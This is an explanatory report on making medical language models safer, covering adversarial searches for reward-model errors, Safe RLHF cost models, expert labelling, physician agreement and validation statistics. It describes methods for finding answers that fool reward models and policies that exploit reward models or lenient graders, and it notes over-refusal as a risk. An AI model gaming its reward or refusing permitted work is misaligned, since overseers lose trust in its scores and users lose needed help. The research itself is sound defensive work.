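The researchers could not show that the classifier had become safer on ordinary outputs. They had people label about 100,000 random passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these. With so few misses to begin with, even this large test could hardly have detected an improvement.

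The final classifier still had serious gaps. Examples that fooled it worked nearly as well on earlier versions, which suggests that most of its weaknesses had been there from the start. Contractors tended to submit borderline cases, in which the text only implied an injury. The researchers found more blatant failures when they used the tool themselves with different tactics. A medical developer should therefore ask pharmacists to look for the most dangerous answer that scores well, because the easiest failures to find may be trivial.

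### Using the reward model to find its own mistakes

A reward model's scores can guide an automatic search for answers that it misjudges. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, which starts from the 5% of training comparisons with the lowest loss. These are the comparisons that the reward model gets right with the most confidence, so uncertainty sampling would rank them last. Earlier work suggested that such examples strongly influence what a reward model learns.

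REFORM then writes variants of the answers in these comparisons, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To find good answers that score badly, it takes the five most likely next tokens from a policy that writes good answers and picks the one that lowers the score most. To find bad answers that score well, it takes the five tokens from a policy trained on reversed preferences instead and picks the one that raises the score most. An extra term in both searches is meant to keep the text readable.

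For methotrexate, the first search might find a correct weekly dose in clumsy prose, and the second might find an incorrect daily dose surrounded by professional-sounding warnings. The search has found a failure if the reward model ranks a good variant below the bad answer it competes with, or a bad variant above the good answer. In one of the paper's examples, a refusal to help with a cyberattack, full of misspellings and stray capital letters, scored −1.2, while an answer that described how to carry out the attack scored 2.1.

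The researchers put the failures into new comparisons with the correct label, added these to the original data and retrained the reward model from scratch. They tested this on two public safety datasets:

| Dataset | Original comparisons | With failures added | Original accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28% | 62.69% |
| BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75% | 67.01% |

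Accuracy here is for unaltered test pairs. Each test used only 512 pairs, so the small declines could be due to chance. The researchers also measured how much accuracy fell when another model altered the answers by padding them, misspelling or capitalising harmful words, or repeating harmful phrases. In the version presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although the reward model became slightly less robust to capitalisation.

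REFORM was less successful at finding bad answers that score too high, which are the more dangerous kind in medicine. It found more of them when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable. The method also used no new human labels and assumed that an answer was good or bad based on which policy wrote it, but a policy trained on reversed preferences could still write a correct dose. Labelling that dose as wrong would teach the reward model a new error, so a pharmacist should check the variants before anyone trains on them.

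Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, concentrated on bad answers that score too high. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy as a searcher, with the following reward:

search reward = target model's score − λ · second model's score

The searcher receives this reward only if the target reward model scores the answer above the starting policy's average. With λ at 2, the reward is 5 if the target scores the answer at 1 and the second model scores it at −2, but −1 if both models score it at 1.

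This search succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. Some gave high scores to answers with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. The researchers then added about 1,000 comparisons in which an ordinary, above-average answer beat one that the search had found, and retrained the reward models from scratch. After two rounds, the search stopped succeeding. Policies could train against the improved reward models for three times as many steps before starting to exploit them.

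The study also helps explain why Gleave and Irving found disagreement to be a poor guide to error. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 on the starting policy's ordinary answers, but −0.70 on the searcher's answers. Disagreement may therefore be most useful for answers far from the training data. However, the search can't find errors that both reward models share, so the target may still have had errors when the search failed after two rounds.

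### Weighting candidates by severity

Neither of these searches accounts for how much harm an error would cause. To include harm, developers can multiply the estimated chance that the reward model is wrong about a pair by a rating of the harm that error would cause. Suppose a pair that differs only in phrasing has a 40% chance of error and a harm rating of 1, while a dosing pair has a 2% chance of error and a harm rating of 100. The phrasing pair scores 0.4 and the dosing pair scores 2, so the pharmacist sees the dosing pair first.

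Multiplying the chance of error by the harm rating can still give confident errors a low score. If the reward models' estimated chance of error for the dosing pair is 0.1%, its score falls to 0.1, below that of the phrasing pair. Developers could set a minimum chance of error, perhaps 1%, for every answer about a high-risk drug. Clinicians should provide the harm ratings, since a reward model that fails to detect a danger would also underrate it.

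Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, built severity into an automatic search. A language model composes prompts from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes both a harmful and a safe answer to each prompt. Another model rates the harm in the policy's own answer from 0 to 5. When an attack succeeds, the search increases the weight of the parts that contributed:

new weight = old weight × (1 + 0.2 · harm/5 + 0.2 · reward/40)

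A harm rating of 5 with a reward of 20 raises the weight by 30%, while a harm rating of 1 with the same reward raises it by 14%. The search therefore returns most often to topics where severe harm receives a high reward. Caps on the reward term and on the weight keep any single topic from dominating the search.

Liang and colleagues are most concerned about cases where the policy gives a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly, because training would then reinforce the harm. They repair the reward model before retraining the policy. They report substantially better safety, but their policy had only 1.7 billion parameters and they used a language model to judge harm.

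### A separate model for harm

A reward model can penalise a dangerous answer and still score it above a safe one because of its other qualities. If an answer gains 5 points for being clear and complete but loses 3 for a dangerous dose, its total of 2 beats a safe but terse answer that scores 1. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) addressed this by training a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm.

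Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, using 14 categories of harm. They then compared answers for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. Labellers agreed 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The cost model learned from both the comparisons and the safety labels. Training pushed the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This made zero the threshold for an acceptable answer, which comparisons alone cannot provide.

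The policy then trained to maximise:

average reward − λ · average cost

Here λ is a weight that rises when the average cost is above a set limit and falls when the cost is below it. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high or low weights sacrificed one goal for the other. Moderate weights improved on the starting model, but by less than the adjustable weight did.

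The researchers ran three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model. After the first round, the policy handled most of the existing safety prompts well, so they began probing it themselves and adding the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Crowdworkers' ratings showed that the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. The test included prompts designed to provoke harm, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

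The method's main weakness is that it limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit for every answer, but replaced it because it was too difficult to enforce. Suppose 1,999 answers have a cost of −1 and one fatal answer has a cost of 1,000. The average is about −0.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the average of the worst 10% of answers is about 4, which exceeds it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulated navigation and movement tasks, where a policy could meet its limit on average while its worst 10% of episodes exceeded it.

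Newer methods use stricter limits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee designed to hold with a chosen high probability. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) compares whole distributions of cost and aims for a trained policy that exceeds any given cost no more often than the starting policy did. This would discourage an increase in fatal answers, but a policy that started with one fatal answer in 2,000 could keep that rate.

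Stricter limits don't help if the cost model is wrong. If it confidently scores daily methotrexate as safe for a patient with arthritis, the fatal answer will count as safe whether the limit applies to the average, the worst 10% or the whole distribution. Developers therefore need to search for the cost model's confident errors too.

### Distorted data and needless refusals

Failures that people or programs have deliberately searched for don't represent ordinary use. If dangerous answers make up one in 2,000 outputs but half of the training examples, a classifier trained on those examples could overestimate the odds of danger about 2,000-fold unless developers correct for the difference. A policy trained against that classifier might learn to refuse harmless questions. Such refusals would themselves be a safety problem, because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions.

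The Redwood classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the searched-for failures probably didn't cause this, since the rate was 25.5% before the researchers added any and 24.5% at the end. The likely cause was the strict threshold, which blocked any sentence with more than about a 0.2% predicted chance of injury. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones, because the language model could generate another sentence. A medical system has fewer alternatives, since a question about a missed dose may have only one right answer.

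The proportion of training examples found by searching for failures makes a large difference. When Pathmanathan and Huang trained a finished reward model further on only the failures from BeaverTails, its accuracy fell to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Retraining from scratch on the failures and the original data gave 67%. Liang and colleagues also mix in ordinary helpfulness data and a dataset designed to reduce needless refusals, and they report that safety improved without an increase in refusals.

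A separate cost model can cause refusals in another way. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that training on comparisons forces the cost model to treat one of two harmless answers as more harmful. In two examples, Safe RLHF's cost model scored safe answers as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. That paper's own classifier, trained on labels for single answers, gave them 0.05 and 0.35. Two examples are weak evidence, and Dai and colleagues had found a plain safety classifier much less effective at reducing harm when used as the cost model. As a compromise, developers could try collecting safety labels for every answer and harm comparisons only for pairs in which experts have marked at least one answer unsafe.

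Developers also have to decide how the cost model should treat refusals. If a patient has taken methotrexate every day for a week by mistake and asks what to do, the safe answer is to tell them to get medical help immediately. A refusal that leaves this out could delay treatment, so pharmacists should label it unsafe.

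## Expert judgement as training data

All the methods for choosing outputs and finding errors end with a person's label, and in medicine the quality of that label is limited by the person's knowledge. In expert labelling, people with a relevant qualification judge outputs, and developers train on their judgements.

In general preference labelling, people choose the answer they like better, and almost any user can say which of two answers is clearer or more polite. Expert labelling covers questions that don't depend on taste and that most users can't answer, such as whether a patient with weak kidneys can safely take a certain dose. It also differs from validation, in which experts' judgements serve only to test a model, although the same pharmacist can do both.

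### What experts can provide

Choosing between two outputs is usually quickest, but the choice doesn't show whether a pharmacist preferred an answer for its dose or its length. A correction is more precise. If the pharmacist changes only "daily" to "weekly", developers can pair the corrected answer with the original, and length or tone can't account for the preference because only the dose differs. Correcting also works when both outputs are wrong, which is when choosing between them is least useful. However, it takes longer, and any mistake the pharmacist overlooks stays in the preferred answer.

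Experts can also write rubrics. A grading model can apply one rubric to thousands of answers, which makes better use of experts' time but also repeats any error in the rubric. Writing criteria is also a different skill from judging answers. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts wrote evaluation criteria with the developers, but struggled because they knew little about AI. They also tired of repetitive tasks and worried about their knowledge becoming training data. When expert input ran short, the team used synthetic data. This was one small team outside medicine, but a hospital could easily run short of expert input too, since its experts also have patients to see.

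Experts can settle disputes between other labellers, which is called adjudication. For example, a senior pharmacist might decide alone or discuss the case with the labellers who disagreed. The reason for the decision can be more useful than the decision itself, because developers can add it to the labelling guidelines or turn it into a rubric criterion.

### The QuarkMed loop

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, describe how Alibaba combined human and automatic labels in a medical model with 32 billion parameters and millions of users. One of its reward models scores medical accuracy. Finding factual errors by hand is expensive, so the developers built this reward model, which they call the honesty reward, in a loop:

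1. They train a language model on answers that people have calibrated, each with written reasoning and a score. This reasoning scorer learns to explain its assessment before giving a number.
2. The reasoning scorer grades several candidate answers to each question, and the developers use the scores to make comparisons.
3. They filter these comparisons, add others that people labelled by hand, and train a reward model on both with the Bradley-Terry formula.
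4. The new reward model scores more candidates. Answers with wrong or ambiguous scores go back to human annotators, and the new labels improve both models.

For methotrexate, the reasoning scorer might give the daily answer a low score because daily dosing is meant for some cancer treatments. The resulting comparison favours the weekly answer. If the reward model later gives two such answers nearly equal scores, an annotator labels them.

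Ambiguous scores are easy to find, but recognising a wrong score requires somebody to know the right one, and the report does not explain how the developers do this. They could look for cases where the reward model and the reasoning scorer disagree. But the reward model learned partly from the reasoning scorer's comparisons, so the two may make the same mistakes, and this method would never send those to an annotator.

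QuarkMed's developers train a separate reward model for helpfulness. Annotators first compare how several models answer tens of thousands of real users' prompts. During reinforcement learning, annotators label new outputs and the developers update the reward model, to stop the policy from raising its score with tricks such as longer answers. This part of QuarkMed is the closest to the retraining rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, but it deals more with what users like than with medical accuracy.

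The report calls the people who relabel outputs "human annotators" and doesn't give their qualifications. Medical experts do work on other parts of the project. They refine answers for supervised fine-tuning, with reference material and other models' answers to consult. They also correct the reference answers for a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. In that stage, a model answers first, and the experts review the cases flagged for discrepancies.

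Li and colleagues found that more accurate training data improved diagnosis, which supports paying for expert corrections. They did not measure the effect of the relabelling loop separately. They compared two training algorithms, which scored 3.84 and 3.49 out of 5 overall, but both used the same reward signals. Testing the loop would require comparing a policy trained against the reward model from before relabelling with one trained against the reward model from after it. They also do not report how often annotators agreed, how accurate the reward models were, or how many answers were sent back for new labels.

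The best argument for the QuarkMed design is that it directs human time to cases where automatic scores have visibly failed. Its use in a large product shows that a company can run such a loop, but it doesn't show how much the loop contributes.

### How often experts agree

HealthBench has the largest set of data on how often physicians agree about AI answers. It contains 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics written by 262 physicians from 26 specialties. For part of the project, physicians read answers from AI models and marked whether each one met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, covering 29,511 cases. Two physicians marked most cases, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

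Agreement of 77.5% sounds high, but the physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree in about 35% of cases:

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.35

Real physicians therefore disagreed only about a third less often than they would by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, would be roughly 0.36. HealthBench reported 55% to 75% agreement between physicians, which must come from a different calculation. The paper also found that a grading model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

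The physicians' disagreement probably depends mostly on details of particular cases, because more than 80% of the variation in marks remained after Borgohain and Mariathas had accounted for the physician and the criterion. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians do not explain the disagreement. No two medical specialties differed significantly in how often their cases caused disagreement.

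Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split over borderline ones. This finding is partly circular, since the same marks defined both quality and disagreement, but the pattern held in a stricter version of the analysis. The pattern also fits Melikidze and colleagues' success with pairs that differ widely in quality, because experts are likely to label such pairs consistently.

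The figures for mental health are similar. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners on conversations involving psychosis, mania, suicide or emotional dependence on AI. These clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the model's responses, or advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable.

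The clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than the older GPT-4o. In OpenAI's automatic tests, compliance on difficult mental health conversations rose from 27% with the previous GPT-5 to 92% with the update. The clinicians' results cannot confirm the size of that improvement because they compared the update with a different model. OpenAI does not say how much of the clinicians' work became training data, or whether any of their ratings were used to train a reward model.

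Expert time is easier to justify in safety-critical fine-tuning than in almost any other work. OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so random sampling is impractical, but clinicians can describe in advance what a dangerous response looks like. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, and outside mental health experts reviewed them.

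### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Developers can reduce individual mistakes by asking several experts. Suppose three pharmacists each pick the better answer 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 ≈ 0.94

Taking the majority vote of three pharmacists instead of one pharmacist's judgement lowers the error rate from 15% to 6%, at three times the cost. Developers can get the same accuracy for less by asking a third pharmacist only when the first two disagree, since a third vote can't overturn two that match. The first two disagree in 25.5% of cases, so each comparison needs about 2.26 judgements on average instead of 3.

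Collecting several expert opinions on each comparison may be a poor use of the budget for ordinary training data. With the same number of judgements, developers could label more than twice as many comparisons once each, and a reward model can average out some random mistakes across similar examples. Several opinions are easier to justify when a single wrong label could do serious harm or would enter a small set of rare, dangerous examples.

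Experts who share training or guidelines also share mistakes. Suppose that on 10% of pairs, all three pharmacists rely on the same outdated guideline and choose the wrong answer. On the other 90%, they make independent mistakes, and each is right 94.4% of the time. Each pharmacist is still right 85% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 89% of the time, instead of the 94% it would reach if all their mistakes were independent.

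The shared mistakes also make the panel look better, because any two of these pharmacists would disagree in only 9% of cases, compared with 25.5% when all mistakes were independent. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that labels are correct. A developer who trained every labeller with the same worked examples could raise agreement while making the labels worse. Recruiting experts from different hospitals or professions would probably lower agreement, but it would give developers a better chance of noticing an outdated rule.

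### What a reward model should learn from a split vote

Suppose ten pharmacists compare two answers about methotrexate. Seven choose A because it is short and clear, and three choose B because it asks about kidney function. If developers record only that A won, training pushes the reward model towards certainty that A is better. If they keep all ten votes, the best-fitting probability that a pharmacist prefers A is 70%, which corresponds to a score gap of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

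Keeping the votes gives a more honest reward model, but the policy does not inherit the 70:30 split. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the policy that maximises the training objective with a KL penalty of strength β:

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 4,800. A policy that initially wrote A and B equally often would almost never write B after training, even though three of the ten experts preferred it. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal policy, but it moves the model toward it.

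Liu and colleagues argue that developers must first decide what the reward model should estimate. It could be the average preference, a particular group's preference, each person's own preference, or a combination meant to be acceptable to everyone. Personal preferences make sense for writing style, but a safe dose shouldn't depend on which pharmacist labelled the data. A group's preference could be appropriate if two countries have different prescribing guidelines and the prompt makes clear where the patient lives.

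For safety, the reasons behind the votes matter more than the count. If the three pharmacists chose B because A could poison a patient with kidney disease, seven votes for clarity should not settle the question. Developers could ask every expert to flag answers that might cause serious harm, and send any flagged answer to adjudication regardless of the vote. However, cautious experts would flag many acceptable answers, which could lead to needless refusals.

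When experts disagree, the best response is sometimes to change the prompt. Borgohain and Mariathas used a separate set of physicians' labels to identify conversations with missing context or ambiguous wording. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high in these conversations as in clear ones. If physicians disagreed about 20% of clear cases, they would disagree about roughly 39% of unclear ones. They disagreed no more often when the medical evidence was uncertain than when it was clear, possibly because doctors can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even when they would treat the patient differently.

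If a prompt leaves out a patient's kidney function, one pharmacist may assume it is normal and another may not. Developers can add the missing detail and collect new votes. They should also keep some prompts incomplete, because real patients leave out details, and label answers that ask for the missing information as better. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better prompts would leave most disputes unresolved.

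### Sending the difficult cases to experts

Routing reduces the time experts spend on easy comparisons. General labellers (or a model) judge every pair first, and experts review only the disputed or high-risk ones. Suppose two general labellers compare 1,000 pairs and disagree about 200. A rule selects another 100 that involve high-risk drugs. At five minutes each, a pharmacist can review these 300 pairs in 25 hours, compared with about 83 hours for all 1,000.

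The remaining 700 pairs are the weak point. If general labellers find confident answers persuasive, they may agree on a wrong one, leaving no dispute to reveal the error. Developers can check this by sending a random 50 of the 700 to the pharmacist as well. If the pharmacist overturns 5 of the 50, about 70 of the 700 labels are probably wrong, and the routing rule needs to change. This check takes about four hours.

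Ideally, developers would predict which cases experts will dispute and request extra opinions only for those. Borgohain and Mariathas tried this with features such as answer length and the criterion's wording. Given one disputed and one undisputed case, their best model ranked the disputed case higher about 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Models that used a numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing. Earlier researchers reached 78% when predicting disagreement about eye scans for diabetic retinopathy, a task with a standard grading scale.

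These results concern disputes between physicians, so disputes between general labellers and experts may be easier to predict. They still suggest that developers should route cases based on observed disagreements and known dangers, such as particular drugs, rather than on a model's predictions of which cases will be controversial.

### Choosing the comparison and the labeller together

Active learning usually treats all labellers as interchangeable. If they differ in skill, developers can choose the comparison and the labeller together. Liu and colleagues describe a common approach, which adds a reliability, c, for each labeller to the Bradley-Terry formula:

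P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c · (r(A) − r(B))))

When c is large, the labeller nearly always picks the answer with the higher true reward. When c is 0, the labeller picks at random. Adding c to the earlier formula for Fisher information gives:

information = c² · p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

Suppose a pharmacist has a reliability of 2 and a general labeller has a reliability of 1. If two answers are almost equally good, each person is about equally likely to choose either one, and the pharmacist's label carries four times as much information. Developers should then ask the pharmacist only if that label costs less than four from the general labeller.

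The result reverses for an easy comparison. If the true gap is 3 points, the general labeller picks the better answer 95% of the time and the pharmacist 99.8% of the time. The factor c² · p(1 − p) is 0.045 for the general labeller but only 0.010 for the pharmacist, because the pharmacist's choice is almost certain in advance. Easy comparisons should therefore go to general labellers even if pharmacists are free.

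This calculation depends on the general labeller making only random mistakes. If laypeople can't tell a weekly dose from a daily one, their reliability on that question is 0, and even a million of their labels would carry no information about it. If they tend to prefer the answer with the wrong dose because it sounds more confident, extra labels would reinforce the error in the reward model. A labeller might also be reliable about diet but not about drug interactions, while many methods assume that each person has one fixed reliability. Liu and colleagues also describe dual active learning, which uses a D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the labeller together. It is meant to handle changes in expertise between contexts.

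It is unclear how much a method like this would gain by choosing among qualified doctors. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed no more or less when judging cases in their own specialty. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had judged, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The differences in marking they measured also reflect leniency, and equally lenient doctors may differ in accuracy. The gain is probably larger when developers choose between a pharmacist and a layperson.

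### Medical models trained on other models' judgements

Some recent medical models use almost no new expert labels. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Chat write a difficult question and a rubric of up to eight criteria from each published case report. GPT-5 Chat also checked the criteria against the case reports, and this removed 11.6% of the criteria. An 8-billion-parameter grader trained on GPT-4.1's judgements scored the policy's answers during training. The policy also trained on medical exam questions with known answers.

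The 27-billion-parameter version scored 71.4 on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks and rubrics written by physicians. Its base model scored 33.3, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5. The benchmark corrects for answer length, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain. Scores on three sets of medical exam questions also rose by 2.7 to 7.3 points, although the extra exam questions used in training probably contributed.

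People checked small samples of the automatic work. A senior medical student reviewed 130 rubrics and rejected 4, or 3.1%. A doctor graded 200 individual criteria, and the small grader agreed with the doctor at a kappa of 0.62, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4.1. Both figures are well above the rough 0.36 between physicians in HealthBench, but the tasks differ. Some of the criteria in Chen and colleagues' rubrics are easy to verify, such as whether a referral letter opens with a required sentence. Only one doctor graded the criteria, so it is unknown how well two doctors would have agreed on them.

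A rejection rate of 3.1% would leave about 300 faulty rubrics in a set of 10,000. Such a fault might look like one in the prompt for writing rubrics, where a sample rubric about leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, deducts 8 points from an answer for mentioning that confirming the diagnosis is crucial. The minus sign is probably a mistake. One bad example may not have harmed the rubrics that GPT-5 Chat wrote, but a doctor reading the prompt would probably notice it.

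The graders also aren't fully independent. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to score the main HealthBench test, and the training grader had learned from GPT-4.1's judgements. If GPT-4.1 gives credit for half-met criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders often do, the policy could learn to exploit this and still score higher on the test. When GPT-5 Chat graded the answers of a smaller model trained in the same way, the improvement was just as large, but GPT-5 Chat had also written the training rubrics. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their checks do not replace expert evaluation.

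In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on heart questions, using rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' medical dataset and a language model as the grader. Accuracy on 500 heart-related HealthBench questions rose from 36% to 50%. An independent clinician then rated 61% of responses clinically acceptable and fewer than 2% unsafe. The clinician was more generous than the automatic test, which is reassuring about the grader, but still found more than a third of the responses not acceptable. A second clinician might have judged them differently.

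The main argument for model-written rubrics is scale. At ten minutes each, a physician would need more than 3,300 hours to write 20,000 rubrics. Models can also rewrite them overnight when guidelines change. Expert judgement still enters indirectly, because doctors wrote the case reports, the exam questions and the benchmark rubrics. This indirect input is weakest where the published record is sparse or out of date, and there a rubric-writing model and a grading model are likely to make the same mistake.

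Developers could combine the two approaches by letting models draft every rubric and having experts check the ones where an error could kill someone. Reviewing 10,000 rubrics at five minutes each would take about 833 hours. If 500 of them concern high-risk drugs such as methotrexate, a pharmacist could check those in about 42 hours.

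## Independent human validation before release

Experts improve the training material when they label comparisons or check rubrics. Developers need a separate expert-labelled validation set to test whether the training worked, because a model can fit its training labels and still be wrong on other examples.

A test may not be independent even if its outputs were kept out of the training data. If one pharmacist follows an outdated guideline and labels both the training comparisons and the validation set, the reward model learns the outdated rule, the policy follows it, and the pharmacist approves the result. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration asks makers of medical software whether mistakes in the reference judgements tend to coincide with the software's own. As with panels of labellers, recruiting from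 different hospitals or professions reduces the overlap in mistakes.

Independent labels can answer three questions about a round:

1. Does the reward model agree with experts on fresh outputs from the current policy?
2. Is the reward model's confidence justified?
3. Is the policy trained against it safer than the policy it would replace?

Developers can answer the first two questions before they retrain the policy, which saves a training run if the reward model is poor. They can answer the third only after the policy is finished.

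### Agreement and calibration

Developers measure agreement by having experts compare pairs of fresh outputs, then counting how often the reward model scores the preferred output higher. Small validation sets give only rough estimates. If the reward model agrees with pharmacists on 85% of 200 pairs, its true agreement rate could plausibly be between 80% and 90%, so a gain of two points since the last round might be due to chance. Pharmacists also disagree with one another, which limits how high the agreement rate can go.

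A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often experts agree with it. Suppose pharmacists label 400 pairs of answers. On 200 of them, the reward model gives its preferred answer about a 60% chance of winning, and pharmacists choose that answer 120 times, or 60%. On the other 200, the predicted chance is about 95%, but pharmacists agree only 170 times, or 85%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between prediction and agreement. Here it is 5 percentage points, because the gap is zero for half of the pairs and 10 points for the rest.

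A common fix, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same constant. Dividing by 1.7 would lower the 95% predictions to about 85%, but it would also lower the accurate 60% predictions to 56%. Temperature scaling never changes which of two answers scores higher, so it can't correct a wrong preference. It can still make training safer, because the policy's objective weighs the scores against a KL penalty with coefficient β. Scores that are 1.7 times too large have the same effect on the policy as a β that is 1.7 times too small.

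A reward model can be well calibrated on average but dangerously wrong on some topics. Suppose it is 95% confident on each of 1,000 pairs, and it is right about all 950 that differ in style but wrong about all 50 that differ in dose. It is perfectly calibrated overall because its accuracy is also 95%. Developers should therefore check high-risk topics separately.

### From a good reward model to a safe policy

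A reward model can agree with experts almost all the time and still produce a dangerous policy. Suppose 1% of the current policy's dosing answers don't mention kidney function, and the reward model scores them half a point above complete answers because they are shorter. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so the reward model can get all of those pairs wrong and still agree with experts on the other 98%.

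Training magnifies the mistake. With β at 0.1, an advantage of half a point multiplies the odds of writing an incomplete answer by about 150. The policy that maximises the training objective would leave out kidney function in 60% of its answers instead of 1%. Real training usually stops short of that, but almost nothing in the validation pairs showed that it would push the policy in this direction. The graders that Liu, Yu and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern. Their performance on a fixed test set varied much less than that of the policies trained against them.

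Experts also have to read the new policy's answers. In a good test, the old and new policies answer the same prompts, and the experts read the answers in shuffled order without knowing which policy wrote each one. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, both policies give unsafe answers to 6, only the old policy does to 4, and only the new policy does to 12. The 6 shared failures matter for the decision to release, but they aren't evidence that one policy is safer than the other. Only one policy failed on each of the other 16 prompts, and on 12 of them it was the new one. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this unfavourable to the new policy would happen about 4% of the time.

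With fewer failures, the same test could easily miss a real decline. To address this, developers can require evidence that the new policy is not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance, called a non-inferiority margin. In an FDA example, a manufacturer wants to retrain software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, to reduce false alarms. To pass, the new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity to real emergencies must stay within a fixed margin of the original's. For a dosing model, developers could require fewer needless refusals and set a limit on any increase in dangerous answers.

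### Estimating risk from selected outputs

Labels from active learning are useful for training but misleading as a measure of risk, because developers chose those outputs for being unusual. Suppose an acquisition score flags 1,000 outputs in a batch of 100,000. Pharmacists label a random sample of 500 flagged outputs and another of 500 from the remaining 99,000. They find 10 failures in the first sample and none in the second.

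Dividing 10 failures by 1,000 labels gives a failure rate of 1%. This is far too high as an estimate for the batch, since flagged outputs make up half of the labels but only 1% of the outputs. A weighted estimate multiplies each group's failure rate by its share of the batch:

0.01 × (10/500) + 0.99 × (0/500) = 0.0002, or 0.02%

That corresponds to 20 failures in 100,000 outputs, one fiftieth of the raw rate. But each label from the unflagged group represents 198 outputs, compared with 2 for each label from the flagged group. If the pharmacists had found a single failure among the unflagged outputs, the estimate would have risen from 20 failures to 218. Finding none in 500 is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.6%, or nearly 600 undetected failures. To avoid misleading readers, a report would need to give both the best estimate of 0.02% and the possible rate of up to about 0.6%.

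The raw rate can also be too low. If a reward model assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes, most failures will be in the unflagged group, and a developer who labels only flagged outputs could find nothing wrong. Weighting can't correct this because it requires every output to have a known, nonzero chance of selection, and a method that always takes the highest-ranked outputs never selects the others.

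The best use of 1,000 labels therefore depends on their purpose. Labelling 100 flagged and 900 unflagged outputs would lower the upper limit on the unflagged group's failure rate from 0.6% to about 0.33%, but would probably find only 2 failures to learn from instead of 10.

Even a correctly weighted rate is an average over all topics. If methotrexate questions make up 0.5% of the traffic, the policy could get every one of them wrong without exceeding an overall error limit of 0.6%. A random sample of 500 outputs would contain only two or three methotrexate answers. Developers need a separate random sample and error limit for each high-risk drug.

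### The rule of three

The 0.6% limit comes from the rule of three. If a policy fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n random, independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately:

p ≈ 3/n

With 500 answers, 3/500 is 0.6%. A policy that failed more often than that would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean sample. The limit falls slowly as the sample grows, so ruling out rare failures takes a lot of expert time. These figures allow five minutes per answer:

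| Failure rate to rule out | Answers needed, with no failures | Pharmacist's time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

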